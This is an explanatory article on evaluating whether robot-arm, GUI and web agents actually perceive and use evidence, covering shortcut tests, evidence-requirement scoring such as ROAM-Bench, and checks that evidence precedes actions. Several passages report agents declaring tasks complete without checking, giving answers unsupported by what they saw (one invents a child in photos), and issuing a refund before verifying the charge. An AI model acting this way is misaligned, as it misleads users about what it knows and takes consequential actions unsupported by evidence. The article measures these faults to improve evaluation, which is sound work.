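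To separate them, the researchers left the soup scene as it was and asked for a different object in it, such as the orange juice. They chose scenes where the juice was not at its training position, so the arm had three distinct places to go. A model using a scene shortcut would go to the soup's position, one using an instruction shortcut would go to where the juice stood in the juice demonstrations, and one using the image would go to the juice.

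| Model | Episodes | Position for the scene's usual task | Requested object's training position | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly ignored the new instruction. The three π models responded to it, but moved the arm to a memorized position and reached the requested object in only 2 of 600 episodes. They would still have passed a test that checked only whether the arm's movement changed with the instruction.

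Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the models internally represented the object's real position. These models process words and image patches as tokens, and attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. In π0.5, when the researchers moved an object, the attention from its name moved with it. Averaged over nine objects, the patches showing the moved object received 6.4 times as much of this attention as the average patch. In the four other models they measured, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5. The vision-language model that all three π models started from also follows moved objects, but π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability by the end of their general robot training, before any training on LIBERO.

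A model can attend to the right place without basing the arm's movement on it, so the researchers blocked parts of the model in turn. An instruction can influence the movement through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens take in information from the words, and the tokens that produce the movement then draw on the image tokens. In the direct pathway, the movement tokens get information straight from the words. Blocking one pathway leaves the image, the instruction and the other pathway intact.

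With neither pathway blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. This count is stricter than the earlier one because it leaves out two tasks where the object had moved to a position the arm had already learned from other tasks. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced the count to 0, while blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. Blocking the direct pathway also raised task success, counted over all the tasks, from 15 episodes to 81. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, because both pathways lead to the same place when nothing has moved.

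π0.5 uses the visual information, but the remembered position usually determines where it reaches. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object under the strict count, which fits with its weak attention to moved objects. The two models' failures look much the same in their behavior, and only the internal tests show that π0.5 had located the object. Fixing π0.5 would require weakening the influence of the remembered position, while π0 would first need to recover the link between names and objects.

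### Phone and computer agents

*Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ran perturbation tests on open agents that operate phones, websites and desktop software from screenshots. It evaluated 18 agents on five benchmarks, but the main perturbation results cover fewer agents, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests used steps that the agent had performed correctly. Sensitivity is the drop in accuracy when the input is changed.

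The changes to the agent's inputs fall into three groups. The visual changes cover the target button with a black block, erase it by filling in from the surrounding pixels, or crop the screenshot to the quarter containing the target and enlarge it. The text changes delete the first word of the step's instruction or replace the instruction with "Click the Amazon APP". The structural changes spoil either the screenshot or the instruction to test whether the agent can act on the other alone.

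The table shows how many percentage points of step accuracy some of the agents lost and how often they still clicked within 50 pixels of their original click after the target was gone.

| Agent | Loss, target covered | Loss, target erased | Same click, target erased | Loss, enlarged quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-8B | 7.4 | 7.7 | 98.7% | 96.2 |
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 | 1.8 | 97.2% | 47.0 |
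| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9 | 27.2 | 64.7% | 56.6 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8 | 36.4 | 56.0% | 42.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 43.5 | 41.0 | 54.8% | 38.9 |

A small loss when the target is missing is a bad sign, because it means the agent clicked where the button used to be. OS-Genesis-8B is the clearest case. It clicked in the same place when the button was gone, and when enlargement moved the button elsewhere, it still clicked near the old coordinates in 95.6% of cases. These agents are more than a year old and much smaller than current commercial models, so the results are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

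Covering a button is a weaker test than moving it. The black block shows the agent where the button was, and even after a clean erasure, the agent may infer the position from the neighbouring icons. It is also unclear what the agent should do when the button is missing. Cheng and colleagues count going back, going home, waiting and declaring the task complete as signs that the agent noticed, but declaring a task complete because a button has vanished is hardly better than clicking where it used to be. Enlargement fits the definition of an intervention test much better because it has a known correct answer, the button's new position.

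Cheng and colleagues define "shortcut" more narrowly than most of this literature. An agent has a *visual shortcut* if it chooses the right action from the current screen alone, and an *action shortcut* if it does so from the instruction alone. They tested scrolling, waiting, pressing back or home, and declaring the task complete. UI-TARS-1.5-7B declared completion correctly 98.9% of the time from the instruction alone. Aguvis-7B pressed back or home correctly 99.6% of the time from the screen alone and 94.8% from the instruction alone, so either input was enough, much as with GiGPO-7B. GUI-Owl-7B was correct only about 2% of the time with either input alone, so it needed both.

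A high action-shortcut score isn't necessarily a fault. The instructions in this test describe single steps, and an agent told to go back to the previous screen doesn't need the screenshot to know which button to press. An agent that declares a task complete without looking at the screen is more worrying, because it can't know whether the task is finished.

### Whether a shortcut matters if the agent succeeds

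A developer might reply that it doesn't matter which inputs an agent acts on as long as it does its job. In a factory where the part always arrives in the same tray, acting on a remembered position is fast and reliable. Chen and Chen accept a version of this point, warning that people could use LOOKOUT to dismiss agents whose reliance on the action list does no harm in deployment.

The developer's reply is correct, but only while the shortcut cue remains reliable, and success on the original test can't show how long that will be. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) makes this condition precise in a simple mathematical model with one reliable feature and one shortcut cue. Training can lead the model to use the cue, which doesn't cause failure by itself. Whether the model fails depends on how the cue correlates with the right answer at test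 time. With training held fixed, the model did fine when that correlation was 0.70 and failed when it was −0.30.

Robot arms can fail after small changes to the cues they rely on. The test tasks in the original LIBERO benchmark repeat the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes, and models that had scored above 90% fell to as low as 0%. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) measured how often π0.5 succeeded as the target was moved along one axis of the table. The model succeeded in every episode with the object in its original place, in 59.5% with it 14 centimetres away, and in 10.5% at 28 centimetres. Objects in a home move more than 14 centimetres every day.

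The failures can also do damage, because the agent keeps acting when its cue is wrong. Zhou and colleagues took the requested bottle of salad dressing off the table, and the arm still closed on the empty spot. When they put a can of soup there, it picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement.

Much larger language models also carry on when an input they need is missing. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and explicitly allowed them to ask what the user wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld and 94.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. When the situation in ALFWorld suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object the agent had just carried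 to a shelf, the model acted in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% when there was still a choice to make. In ordinary use, the obvious next step is usually what the user wants, so taking it improves the agent's success score, but an agent that takes it in a shop without knowing the task may buy the wrong thing.

Whether an agent can safely rely on a cue therefore depends on who controls the cue. If the software always builds the action list from the true state of the game, relying on the list is safe, and the developer should say so when reporting the score. Relying on where the mugs are is riskier, because nobody can guarantee that they will stay there.

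### Lack of perception or lack of exposure

These tests put agents in situations they never met in training, so an agent may do badly because the situation is unfamiliar, even if it perceives everything in it. An ALFWorld agent, for example, has never seen a list with false entries or a valid action that fails for no reason. Chen and Chen acknowledge that this explanation may apply to their own results.

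An agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to perception. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot-arm model that receives the target's location from a separate program. The model succeeded less often when objects moved, even though the program still marked them correctly, so it had the right location but couldn't adapt its movement. Moving the target can also make a task impossible. Singh and Kanjilal found that in five of ten tasks, the target started beyond the arm's reach at the largest displacement along one axis.

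Before any retraining, an evaluator can check whether edited text itself confuses an agent by including edits that are just as artificial as the test edits but shouldn't change the action. Adding an unrelated object or reordering a description changed GiGPO-7B's choices about as much as sampling it again did (0.21 against 0.20, on a scale where 1 means completely different choices), so the editing itself didn't confuse it.

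Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, combine both kinds of edit in one score for robot arms. Let S be the share of the required change in movement that the model makes when the change matters, and R the size of its unnecessary reaction when it doesn't, relative to a normal movement. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is

GF = 2 × S × (1 − R) / (S + (1 − R))

For example, if a model makes half the required correction when the target moves (S = 0.5) and drifts by a fifth of a normal movement when only a distractor appears (R = 0.2), it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3, or 0.62. A model that ignores its camera scores 0 because S is 0, even though it never reacts to distractors.

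It also helps to check what an agent does when it fails. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports a "shortcut rate", the percentage of changed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the misleading cue suggests. A confused robot should make scattered errors, but the 796 of 800 grasps at the old position all follow one pattern, so a specific habit produced them. They don't show whether the models could have learned otherwise from different training.

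To find out whether an agent fails on perturbed games because it never trained on them, an evaluator needs to fine-tune an agent on such games and test it again, which Chen and Chen name as the next step. A good version of this test would use two copies of the same agent. One would train on games with decoy lists and failing actions, and the other would train for just as long on ordinary games. Both would then play perturbed games with new layouts. If only the first copy recovers, the original agent lacked exposure. If neither recovers, lack of exposure is a poor explanation, and it becomes more likely that the agent fails to perceive or use the input. Some of the training lists must stay accurate, or the agent could pass by learning to ignore all lists.

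The copy with ordinary training matters because extra training can make the problem worse. Liu, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on complete tasks, then kept a situation fixed and swapped in a different task. In most settings, the models repeated the action for the old task more often as training went on. Part of this rise may be because an untrained model is less likely to produce the recorded action at all.

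Published work comes close to this control for robot arms. Singh and Kanjilal trained a model on 132,610 simulated demonstrations, nearly all with the objects rearranged. It succeeded in 96.5% of episodes with swapped objects, compared with 19.5% for π0.5. But their model also receives an explicit list of objects and positions, so the gain can't be attributed to the training data alone. When the researchers shuffled the positions in the list and left the camera images unchanged, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which shows that the model acts on the list. Removing the list did not reduce success in those layouts, because the images were enough, so a removal test would have missed how strongly the model follows the list when it has it.

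*PerturBot* offers a better comparison because it uses one model, π0.5, and changes only the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, a real robot arm failed in 68% of trials in which a distracting object was near its wrist camera. Adding such objects to the training images, without changing the correct movement, reduced the failure rate to 36%. Training on noisy or missing images instead gave a rate of 60%, which is too close to 68% to distinguish with 50 trials each. This suggests that training on unusual images in general doesn't help much, and that the model needed examples in which the most prominent object was not the target. With two further changes to the data, the failure rate fell to 20%, and success on ordinary tasks doubled from 42% to 84%.

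So lack of exposure probably explains a good part of these failures, and changing the training data is worth trying. The original agents still go to the wrong place when an object moves.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence for π0.5 without retraining it. They turned their blocking experiment into a correction that strengthens the grounding pathway and suppresses the direct one each time the model plans a movement. On the ten tasks with swapped objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Interfering with a model's internals puts it in a very unfamiliar condition, which could easily explain worse performance but not a doubling of success. The model therefore already had much of the perception and skill it needed for the swapped-object tasks. The barbecue sauce was an exception. Its name drew no more attention to the bottle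 than the names of other objects did, and the correction added no successful reaches, so the model may have failed to find the bottle.

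## Measuring whether the agent gathered the evidence it needed

An intervention test shows which inputs an agent tends to act on, but not whether the agent had the evidence for its answer in a particular run. Evaluators also usually can't edit a live website to run such a test. They can instead list what the agent must observe and check each recorded run against that list.

### Writing the requirements

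Nam and colleagues want each requirement to be observable, necessary, and independent of any one answer or route. Suppose a user wants compact furniture for occasional guests in a small flat. The list should require the agent to find any product a guest can sleep on, to see on the page that it suits a small room, and to see details such as its price and dimensions. It should not require the agent to type "sofa bed" into the search box, because the agent could reach the same products through a menu or recommend a folding mattress.

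Under the guidelines, annotators list a fact as necessary if an answer given without verifying it would be a lucky guess. If a user asks for yoga clothes that stretch and absorb sweat, an agent that never saw a description of the fabric could only guess, so the fabric belongs on the list. Most lists have about three items.

Two annotators independently wrote requirements for 50 tasks, without seeing the original lists, to test whether different people would write the same ones. A third annotator judged the two versions equivalent for 48 of the 50 tasks and found that the original lists met the criteria for 49. This is encouraging, but only one person judged equivalence, and everyone worked from the same guidelines. Annotators with different guidelines might well disagree more.

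The evaluator should finalize the list of required evidence before running any model, as Ran and colleagues did for ROAM-Bench. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to drop a requirement that a strong agent keeps missing.

Each requirement also needs a rule for when the agent has met it. The loosest rule in use counts a web page as evidence once the agent has opened it, even if the agent never scrolled down to the relevant line. Nam and colleagues require the fact to be visible in a screenshot. Ran and colleagues can look up which objects appear in each simulated camera image, and they require the object to pass a visibility threshold in the image the model received. Passing that threshold still doesn't show that the model noticed the object.

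The evidence for a count includes every place where another object might be, as well as the objects themselves. In one ROAM-Bench scene, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol correctly reported six mirrors after seeing only five. In another, Kimi K3.1 Pro correctly reported four side tables and had seen all four, but it never looked into the steam room, so it couldn't rule out a fifth.

### Necessary evidence and sufficient evidence

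Evidence is necessary if the answer would be unjustified without it, and sufficient if it settles the answer. For example, a household robot has to see the stove's controls to know whether the stove is off. A blurred view from across the kitchen would meet that requirement, but it would not be sufficient if the robot couldn't tell which way the knobs point.

ROAM-Bench scores the two separately. Each run gets three checks, each scored 1 or 0. A is the outcome check and N is the evidence check, both described earlier. S passes if N passes and further tests suggest that the observations were good enough to settle the answer. The table shows how N and S differ for five of the 11 task types.

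| Task | N requires | S also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Count objects across rooms | Seeing every counted object, and entering or seeing into every room in the search area | Entering every room and seeing every object clearly |
| Say which object is nearer | Seeing the reference object and every candidate | Depth data that put the right candidate nearest by more than the measurement error |
| Estimate a room's area | Entering the room | Usable depth views from inside the room in at least three of four directions |
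| Measure a gap between furniture | Seeing both pieces | Both pieces in one view, with depth data that give the right width |
| Move an object | Picking up the right object, then placing it at the destination | The object resting on the destination after release |

N can be weak. For example, an agent meets the only requirement for estimating a room's area if it walks into the room and faces the nearest wall.

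S, on the other hand, requires more evidence than a person needs. People did 100 of the tasks through the same interface as the models and got 84 right, always with N satisfied. They satisfied S on 73 tasks and got 70 of those right. The other 14 correct answers, one in six, came from observations that were insufficient under S. Ran and colleagues use S only as a diagnostic and leave it out of the main score.

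### Coverage and the all-or-nothing score

A list of requirements can produce two different scores. If a task has K requirements and the agent met m of them,

coverage = m / K

The all-or-nothing score is 1 if m = K and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then averages either score over all tasks.

Coverage gives partial credit, so it can show that an agent is improving before it completes any list of required evidence. But coverage can also be high when the agent rarely has everything it needs. An agent that meets each of four requirements 80% of the time, independently, has an average coverage of 80% but meets all four in only 41% of runs (0.8⁴).

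A missing fact matters most when it decides the answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents on 1,800 tasks using ten websites built for the purpose. Many tasks ask for an item that meets several conditions and include decoys with the same title, price and category as the target. The decoys differ only in a detail such as the seller, which the agent can see only by opening the item's page. The software behind each site records what the agent has seen, and the researchers report "informational coverage", the share of task-relevant attributes that the agent has seen.

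UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open agent, had 80.3% coverage but succeeded in only 37.1% of tasks. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 96.3% coverage and succeeded in 85.3%. The fifth of the attributes that UI-TARS missed probably included many of those that separate target from decoy. These gaps don't explain every failure, because even when UI-TARS had found the right item, it completed the task only 73.9% of the time.

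With an all-or-nothing score, an agent can't make up for missing the decisive fact by gathering several trivial ones. But one badly chosen requirement can cause an otherwise sound run to fail.

### Strict success in simulated buildings

The main score in ROAM-Bench is all-or-nothing. Ran and colleagues call it strict task success and define it as

T = A × N

Since A and N are each 1 or 0, T is 1 only when the agent is right and has met every requirement. The average of A minus the average of T is the share of runs in which the agent was right without all the required evidence.

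The 27 environments include homes, offices and shops with up to 13 rooms. The agent may take up to 25 actions per room and may call up its own earlier images before answering. The table's second-to-last column leaves out the landmark tasks described earlier, in which the agent is told to find two landmarks but can work out the requested direction from supplied positions. The counts in that column are derived from the published results by task type. The last column shows how often the agent was wrong even though S had passed.

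| Agent | A | N | T | A − T | A − T without landmark tasks | Wrong although S passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 73.2% | 83.6% | 69.2% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 27 of 170 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 58.8% | 67.6% | 46.8% | 12.0 | 7.3 | 44 of 142 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.4% | 63.2% | 40.0% | 14.4 | 7.7 | 45 of 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44.0% | 53.2% | 31.6% | 12.4 | 7.3 | 41 of 103 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 55.2% | 28.4% | 15.6 | 8.2 | 53 of 116 |
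| GPT-5.6-sol | 34.4% | 38.0% | 19.2% | 15.2 | 7.7 | 37 of 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19.2% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 8.8 | 4.5 | 43 of 59 |
| People (100 tasks) | 84.0% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 0 | 0 | 3 of 73 |

GPT-6-astra loses four points under the strict score, while GPT-5.6-sol loses nearly half of its successes. People's score doesn't change, because they failed all eight tasks in which they missed required evidence. This suggests that the requirements were mostly well chosen, but the sample is small, so people may still occasionally succeed without the evidence.

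### One requirement that accounts for half the gap

Landmark tasks account for 106 of the 206 runs with a correct outcome but unmet requirements. On these tasks, the seven models gave the right direction in 180 of 210 runs but had seen both landmarks in only 74 of those 180.

The landmark requirement therefore fails the lucky-guess test of Nam and colleagues. Ran and colleagues list its purpose as completing the prescribed exploration, whereas most of the other requirements concern information needed for the answer. N counts both kinds of requirement, so T alone doesn't distinguish between them.

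Skipping instructions and guessing are both faults. An employee who is asked to inspect two fire exits and report back has done the job badly if they skip the exits, even if the report contains no false statement. But a developer would fix the two faults in different ways, so an evaluator should keep separate lists for evidence and for instructions. If the 30 landmark tasks, out of 250 in total, needed only a correct answer, GPT-5.6-sol's strict success would rise from 19.2% to 27.6%, and GPT-6-astra's from 69.2% to 70.8%. An evaluator should therefore check how much one task type lowers a strict score before trusting it.

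The other 100 runs look more like guessing. In 85 of them, the agent hadn't seen every object the question was about. These runs are also most common where a guess is likely to succeed. To say which object is nearer, an agent only has to pick from a few candidates. The models picked correctly 72 times, and in 27 of those cases they hadn't seen all the objects. An answer about a gap's width must be within 10 centimetres, so guessing rarely works. The models got 37 of these answers right and had seen both pieces of furniture every time.

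### Errors made with the evidence in hand

GPT-6-astra was wrong in 27 of the 170 runs that passed S, or 15.9%. GPT-5.6-sol was wrong in 47.4% of such runs, and people in 4.1%. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because each agent passed S on a different set of tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the tenfold difference between GPT-5.6-sol and people.

Across all seven models, the answer was right in 64% of runs that passed S, 57% of runs that passed N but not S, and 27% of runs that failed N. Runs that met the basic requirements (N) were much more likely to be right than runs that didn't, but those that also passed the stricter check (S) were only slightly more likely to be right than those that passed N alone. Easier tasks and stronger models probably account for part of both differences.

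Ran and colleagues had each model answer 139 tasks again, with better input and no further exploration, to find out what the agents lacked.

| Input for the final answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original run | 45.2% |
| Original run, with all relevant images from that run put in front of the model again | 49.4% |
| Original run, with views from other runs, including objects it had missed | 58.4% |
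| Images from a route planned with full knowledge of the scene | 64.9% |
| The same images with depth data, camera positions and calibration | 77.6% |

Reminding the models of what they had already seen raised their scores by about four points, while showing them views from other runs raised scores by 13. Missing evidence therefore caused a good number of the wrong answers. The researchers did not rerun the original condition, so part of each gain may come from answering a second time.

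The last row also bears on the errors made after S had passed. For questions about distance and direction, S checks whether a program could answer them from depth data. Adding depth data to the same images raised accuracy by almost 13 points, so models evidently have trouble judging distances from pictures alone. A model may therefore fail on evidence that is sufficient for the program. But even with everything supplied, more than a fifth of the answers were wrong.

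### Three success rates on live websites

In a simulator, the evaluator knows where every object is, but on a live website the only record of what the agent could have seen is its screenshots. Nam and colleagues ran six agents on 70 English and 150 Korean tasks and used a model judge to score the saved screenshots. The judge agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample.

The tasks come in three types, according to the gap between the user's request and the website. In the first, the user's everyday words differ from the site's labels. In the second, the request implies conditions that the user doesn't state, as with the furniture for guests. The third depends on visual details, such as a badge, a colour or a product photo.

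Each run gets three marks of 1 or 0: s for completing the task, e for having seen all the required evidence, and g for an answer whose main claims the evidence supports. The benchmark reports three averages:

task success = average of s

evidence success = average of s × e

grounded success = average of s × e × g

The first two correspond to A and T in ROAM-Bench. Grounded success adds a check on the content of the agent's answer. These are the results for the English tasks.

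| Agent | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| Fara-7B | 57.1% | 50.0% | 35.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.3% | 35.7% | 22.9% |

Gemini stays first, but Claude falls from second place to a tie for fourth, behind GPT and MolmoWeb, an open model with only 8 billion parameters. Claude completed 56 tasks and MolmoWeb completed 40, but Claude's answers were fully grounded in 25 tasks and MolmoWeb's in 32. On the 21 English tasks with unstated conditions, Gemini and Claude tie for first on task success at 81.0%, but GPT leads on grounded success with 52.4%, compared with 42.9% for Gemini and 23.8% for Claude.

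This reordering does not hold generally. On the Korean tasks, the three commercial agents keep the same order, with grounded success of 45.3% for Gemini, 30.0% for Claude and 27.3% for GPT. On the 21 English tasks, the GPT agent leads Gemini by only two tasks. The commercial agents ran in May 2026 on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, models that have since had several successors.

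### Answers without evidence and answers that go beyond it

The drop from task success to evidence success comes from runs that Nam and colleagues call "hallucinated success". In one of them, the agent never left the front page of Coursera, a site for online courses. It still recommended a Google course in data analytics and described it as suitable for beginners, which it could only have known from training. Three annotators reviewed 27 of the Gemini agent's runs with this label, and all three agreed that required evidence was missing in 25 of them.

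The drop from evidence success to grounded success measures "claim-ungrounded success", in which the agent saw what it needed but added unsupported claims. One agent looked at photos of a recreation area, as the task required, and then told the user that they showed a child playing in the sand. Human annotators found no such child in the photos. An agent with this fault needs to claim less, whereas one that answers without seeing the necessary evidence needs to look further first.

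The Korean results show how different two agents can be in this respect. The counts come from the published rates.

| Agent (150 Korean tasks) | Task successes | Evidence missing | Evidence seen, claims go beyond it | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 122 | 16 | 38 | 68 |
| Claude | 111 | 48 | 18 | 45 |
| GPT | 85 | 19 | 25 | 41 |

Claude lacked evidence in most of its ungrounded successes, while Gemini had the evidence in most of its own but overstated it. A single figure for ungrounded success would not show this difference.

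Grounded runs were not consistently longer than successful runs overall, as we would expect if agents missed evidence because they stopped too soon. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's successful runs averaged 18.9 steps, and the grounded ones among them averaged 15.9. For Claude, the figures were 12.8 and 17.4. On the English tasks, the two averages differed by less than two steps for each agent.

These averages understate the differences, because the successes include every grounded run. Claude's Korean successes averaged about 18 steps when it had seen the evidence and about 6 when it had not. Gemini's averaged about 17 steps with the evidence and 28 without. Claude seems to have answered before looking properly, while Gemini looked for a long time, missed what it needed and answered anyway. Taking more steps might therefore help Claude but probably not Gemini. In ROAM-Bench, too, the number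 of actions is a poor guide to whether an agent gathered the evidence. GPT-6-astra used the fewest actions of any model, 44 per run on average, and met the requirements most often, while Kimi K3.1 Pro used the most, 79, and met them in 55.2% of runs.

Telling an agent to rely on the website can reduce unsupported answers without making the agent better at finding evidence. When Nam and colleagues instructed the Gemini agent not to use its internal knowledge, its English successes without evidence fell from 12 to 5, but its grounded successes also fell, from 39 to 34. Adding worked examples of careful browsing reduced the two counts further, to 3 and 32.

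### Investigating, reasoning and deciding

Agents can often make the correct decision without checking the evidence because the likely answer is usually right. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) presents tasks in which the first impression is often wrong. The agent makes decisions as a customer-service worker, a forum moderator or a Wikipedia reviewer. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the customer's order history, or a harmless-looking post may turn out to be part of a coordinated campaign when the agent reads what the same users wrote elsewhere.

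The benchmark has 750 tasks. The experiments use a sample of 115 and eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer current. Each run gets three main scores:

- Investigation accuracy is the share of required pages that the agent visited, so it is a form of coverage.
- Reasoning accuracy is a mark from 0 to 1 that another model gives to the agent's written explanation, after comparing it with the true facts and the right verdict.
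- Decision accuracy is 1 for the right verdict, 0.8 for an acceptable alternative and 0 for anything else. For instance, flagging a fraudulent refund for monitoring counts as an acceptable alternative to denying it.

The table shows the averages over the eight models, together with the change when the prompt included hints about where to look.

| Tasks | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision | Investigation with hints | Decision with hints |
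|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia review | 29.9% | 36.7% | 53.9% | +3.2 | 0 |
| Shop refunds and fraud | 37.7% | 31.2% | 41.2% | +16.0 | +11.4 |
| Forum moderation | 48.8% | 26.3% | 64.9% | +9.0 | +7.9 |

The agents' decision accuracy was higher than their reasoning accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and task area. (Sakib and colleagues count 22, but their results show 21.) The difference was largest in forum moderation, where Alibaba's Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7% for its decisions and 30.3% for its reasoning. Overall, 12.6% of recorded runs contained made-up facts.

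However, the two scores aren't on the same scale. A decision is a choice from a short list, so an agent can earn points by luck, which is unlikely with a written explanation. In the Wikipedia tasks, the agent can approve, flag, revert or escalate an edit. If one of the other three verdicts earns 0.8 points as an acceptable alternative to the correct one, choosing at random would average 45% ((1 + 0.8) / 4). The models averaged 53.9%. Some of the difference between the decision and reasoning scores therefore comes from how they are scored. The models' low margin over chance still supports the main conclusion that many correct decisions did not rest on the evidence.

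The investigation score has a similar problem, which Sakib and colleagues point out. Each Wikipedia task requires three or four articles, and the page that opens automatically can be one of them. An agent that goes nowhere would then score 25–33%. The eight models scored between 28.6% and 33.3%, so they may have done almost no investigating. To correct for this, an evaluator can leave out whatever the harness provides. If g of the K required pages are open at the start and the agent has seen m in total, then

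evidence seeking = (m − g) / (K − g)

An agent that stays on the opening page scores 0 on this measure.

Agents could have found more evidence than they did. When given hints about the kind of evidence to look for, such as a user's actual comments, they visited more of the required pages and made better decisions in the shop and forum tasks. The reported gains are somewhat inflated because each is the better result from two kinds of hint.

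In the Wikipedia tasks, hints did not improve decisions on average, and five of the eight models did worse. Sakib and colleagues suggest that agents have trouble overriding a coherent first impression even after they find evidence against it, though they say only a direct experiment could confirm this. The agents may simply have had little new evidence that could have changed their decisions, since hints raised investigation by only 3.2 points in these tasks.

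### Stopping early

An agent's unused budget is another sign that it stopped too soon. In *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), agents had up to 78 steps to read two handwritten digits in an image through a small, movable window. Of 1,600 runs in which the agents kept written notes, 323 ended with a one-digit answer. These runs used about 15 steps, and in 238 of them the agent had seen no part of the other digit. It had often reached a nearly blank area and taken it for the end of the sequence.

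The agents did better when they had seen more of the digits, but they still usually failed. They read both digits correctly in 1.0% of runs in which they had seen a quarter or less of one digit, and in 26.0% of runs in which they had seen more than three quarters of both. To find out whether the agents lacked evidence or failed to use it, the researchers pasted each agent's glimpses into a single image, in their proper places, and asked the same model to read it. Claude-5-Opus went from 13% to 67% correct without seeing anything new. Its glimpses had therefore been sufficient in most runs, and its difficulty was in putting them together. Evaluators could run the same test on other agents by giving them back the evidence they had collected in a more organized form.

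### The right object for the wrong command

An agent can also use its whole budget, look at the right object and still miss the evidence it needs. *Seeing What Execution Needs* (Jian and Xu, 2026) tested this at a simulated coffee workstation. The agent receives a command and chooses a few of twelve camera views, then a fixed script moves the robot arm. To place a cup under the spout, the agent needs to see whether the two line up and whether there is enough clearance, while serving the same cup requires seeing how full it is and whether it is stable.

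One simple rule selected views that showed useful-looking parts of objects, regardless of the command. Its views showed what the command required in 46.7% of cases and what some other command required in 73.3%. It succeeded in 19.7% of cases, all of them in serving, one of five tasks. Seven vision-language models, which saw all twelve views before choosing three, succeeded in 26.0–42.9% of cases. A program by Jian and Xu succeeded in 98.9%, but it had labels listing the parts each camera normally shows, so its score is not a fair target for models that have only the pictures.

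Evaluators should specify the fact the agent needs to observe, not just the object. The check "the agent saw the cup" would pass in both tasks, but "the agent saw the clearance between the cup and the spout" passes only when the agent has the evidence for placing the cup.

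## Checking that the evidence came before the action

When an agent's only output is a final answer, everything it observed came before that answer, so an evaluator can check the evidence over the whole run. But many agents act partway through a run. A customer-service agent, for example, may issue a refund and only then open the customer's account, and its coverage over the whole run will still be 100%.

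Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, study tool calls that change records or have other outside effects, which they call consequential actions. Their condition for a supported action is

Supported(a) ⇔ for every r in R(a), the agent established r before a

where a is the action and R(a) is the set of facts it requires. An action that comes before its requirements are complete is premature, even if it turns out to be right.

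### Two charges of the same amount

Suppose a customer has two charges of $49.99, C1 and C2. They ask for a refund of C2 as a duplicate, and for a notice once the refund has gone through. In this example, adapted from Lin and colleagues, the refund has three requirements: C2 is a duplicate, it is currently eligible for a refund, and its amount is $49.99. The table shows one possible run.

| Time | Source | Entity | Fact | Requirements met for refunding C2 |
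|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Agent reads charge C1 | C1 | Amount $49.99, eligible for a refund | 0 of 3 |
| Step 2 | Agent refunds $49.99 on C2 | Refund of C2 | Succeeded, refund number R42 | 0 of 3 |
| Step 3 | Agent reads charge C2 | C2 | Amount $49.99, duplicate of C1, was eligible before the refund | 3 of 3 |
| Step 4 | Agent notifies the customer, quoting R42 | Notice | Sent | 3 of 3 |

The agent refunded the right charge for the right amount, so the run passes an outcome check. It also passes a coverage check, because the agent had seen all three facts by the end. Only a check at step 2 shows that the agent knew nothing about C2 when it issued the refund. If the agent had made the same four calls but read C2 before issuing the refund, the refund would have been supported.

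Reading C1 doesn't support refunding C2, even though the amounts are the same. C2 could be a separate purchase, or its refund period could have ended. A scoring program that only checks whether "$49.99" and "eligible" appear somewhere before the refund would not detect that the evidence is about C1. Lin and colleagues therefore keep an evidence ledger, a list that ties each fact to the call that returned it and to the entity and state it describes, as the table's columns do. When the program reaches the refund of C2, it searches the ledger for earlier entries about C2 and finds none.

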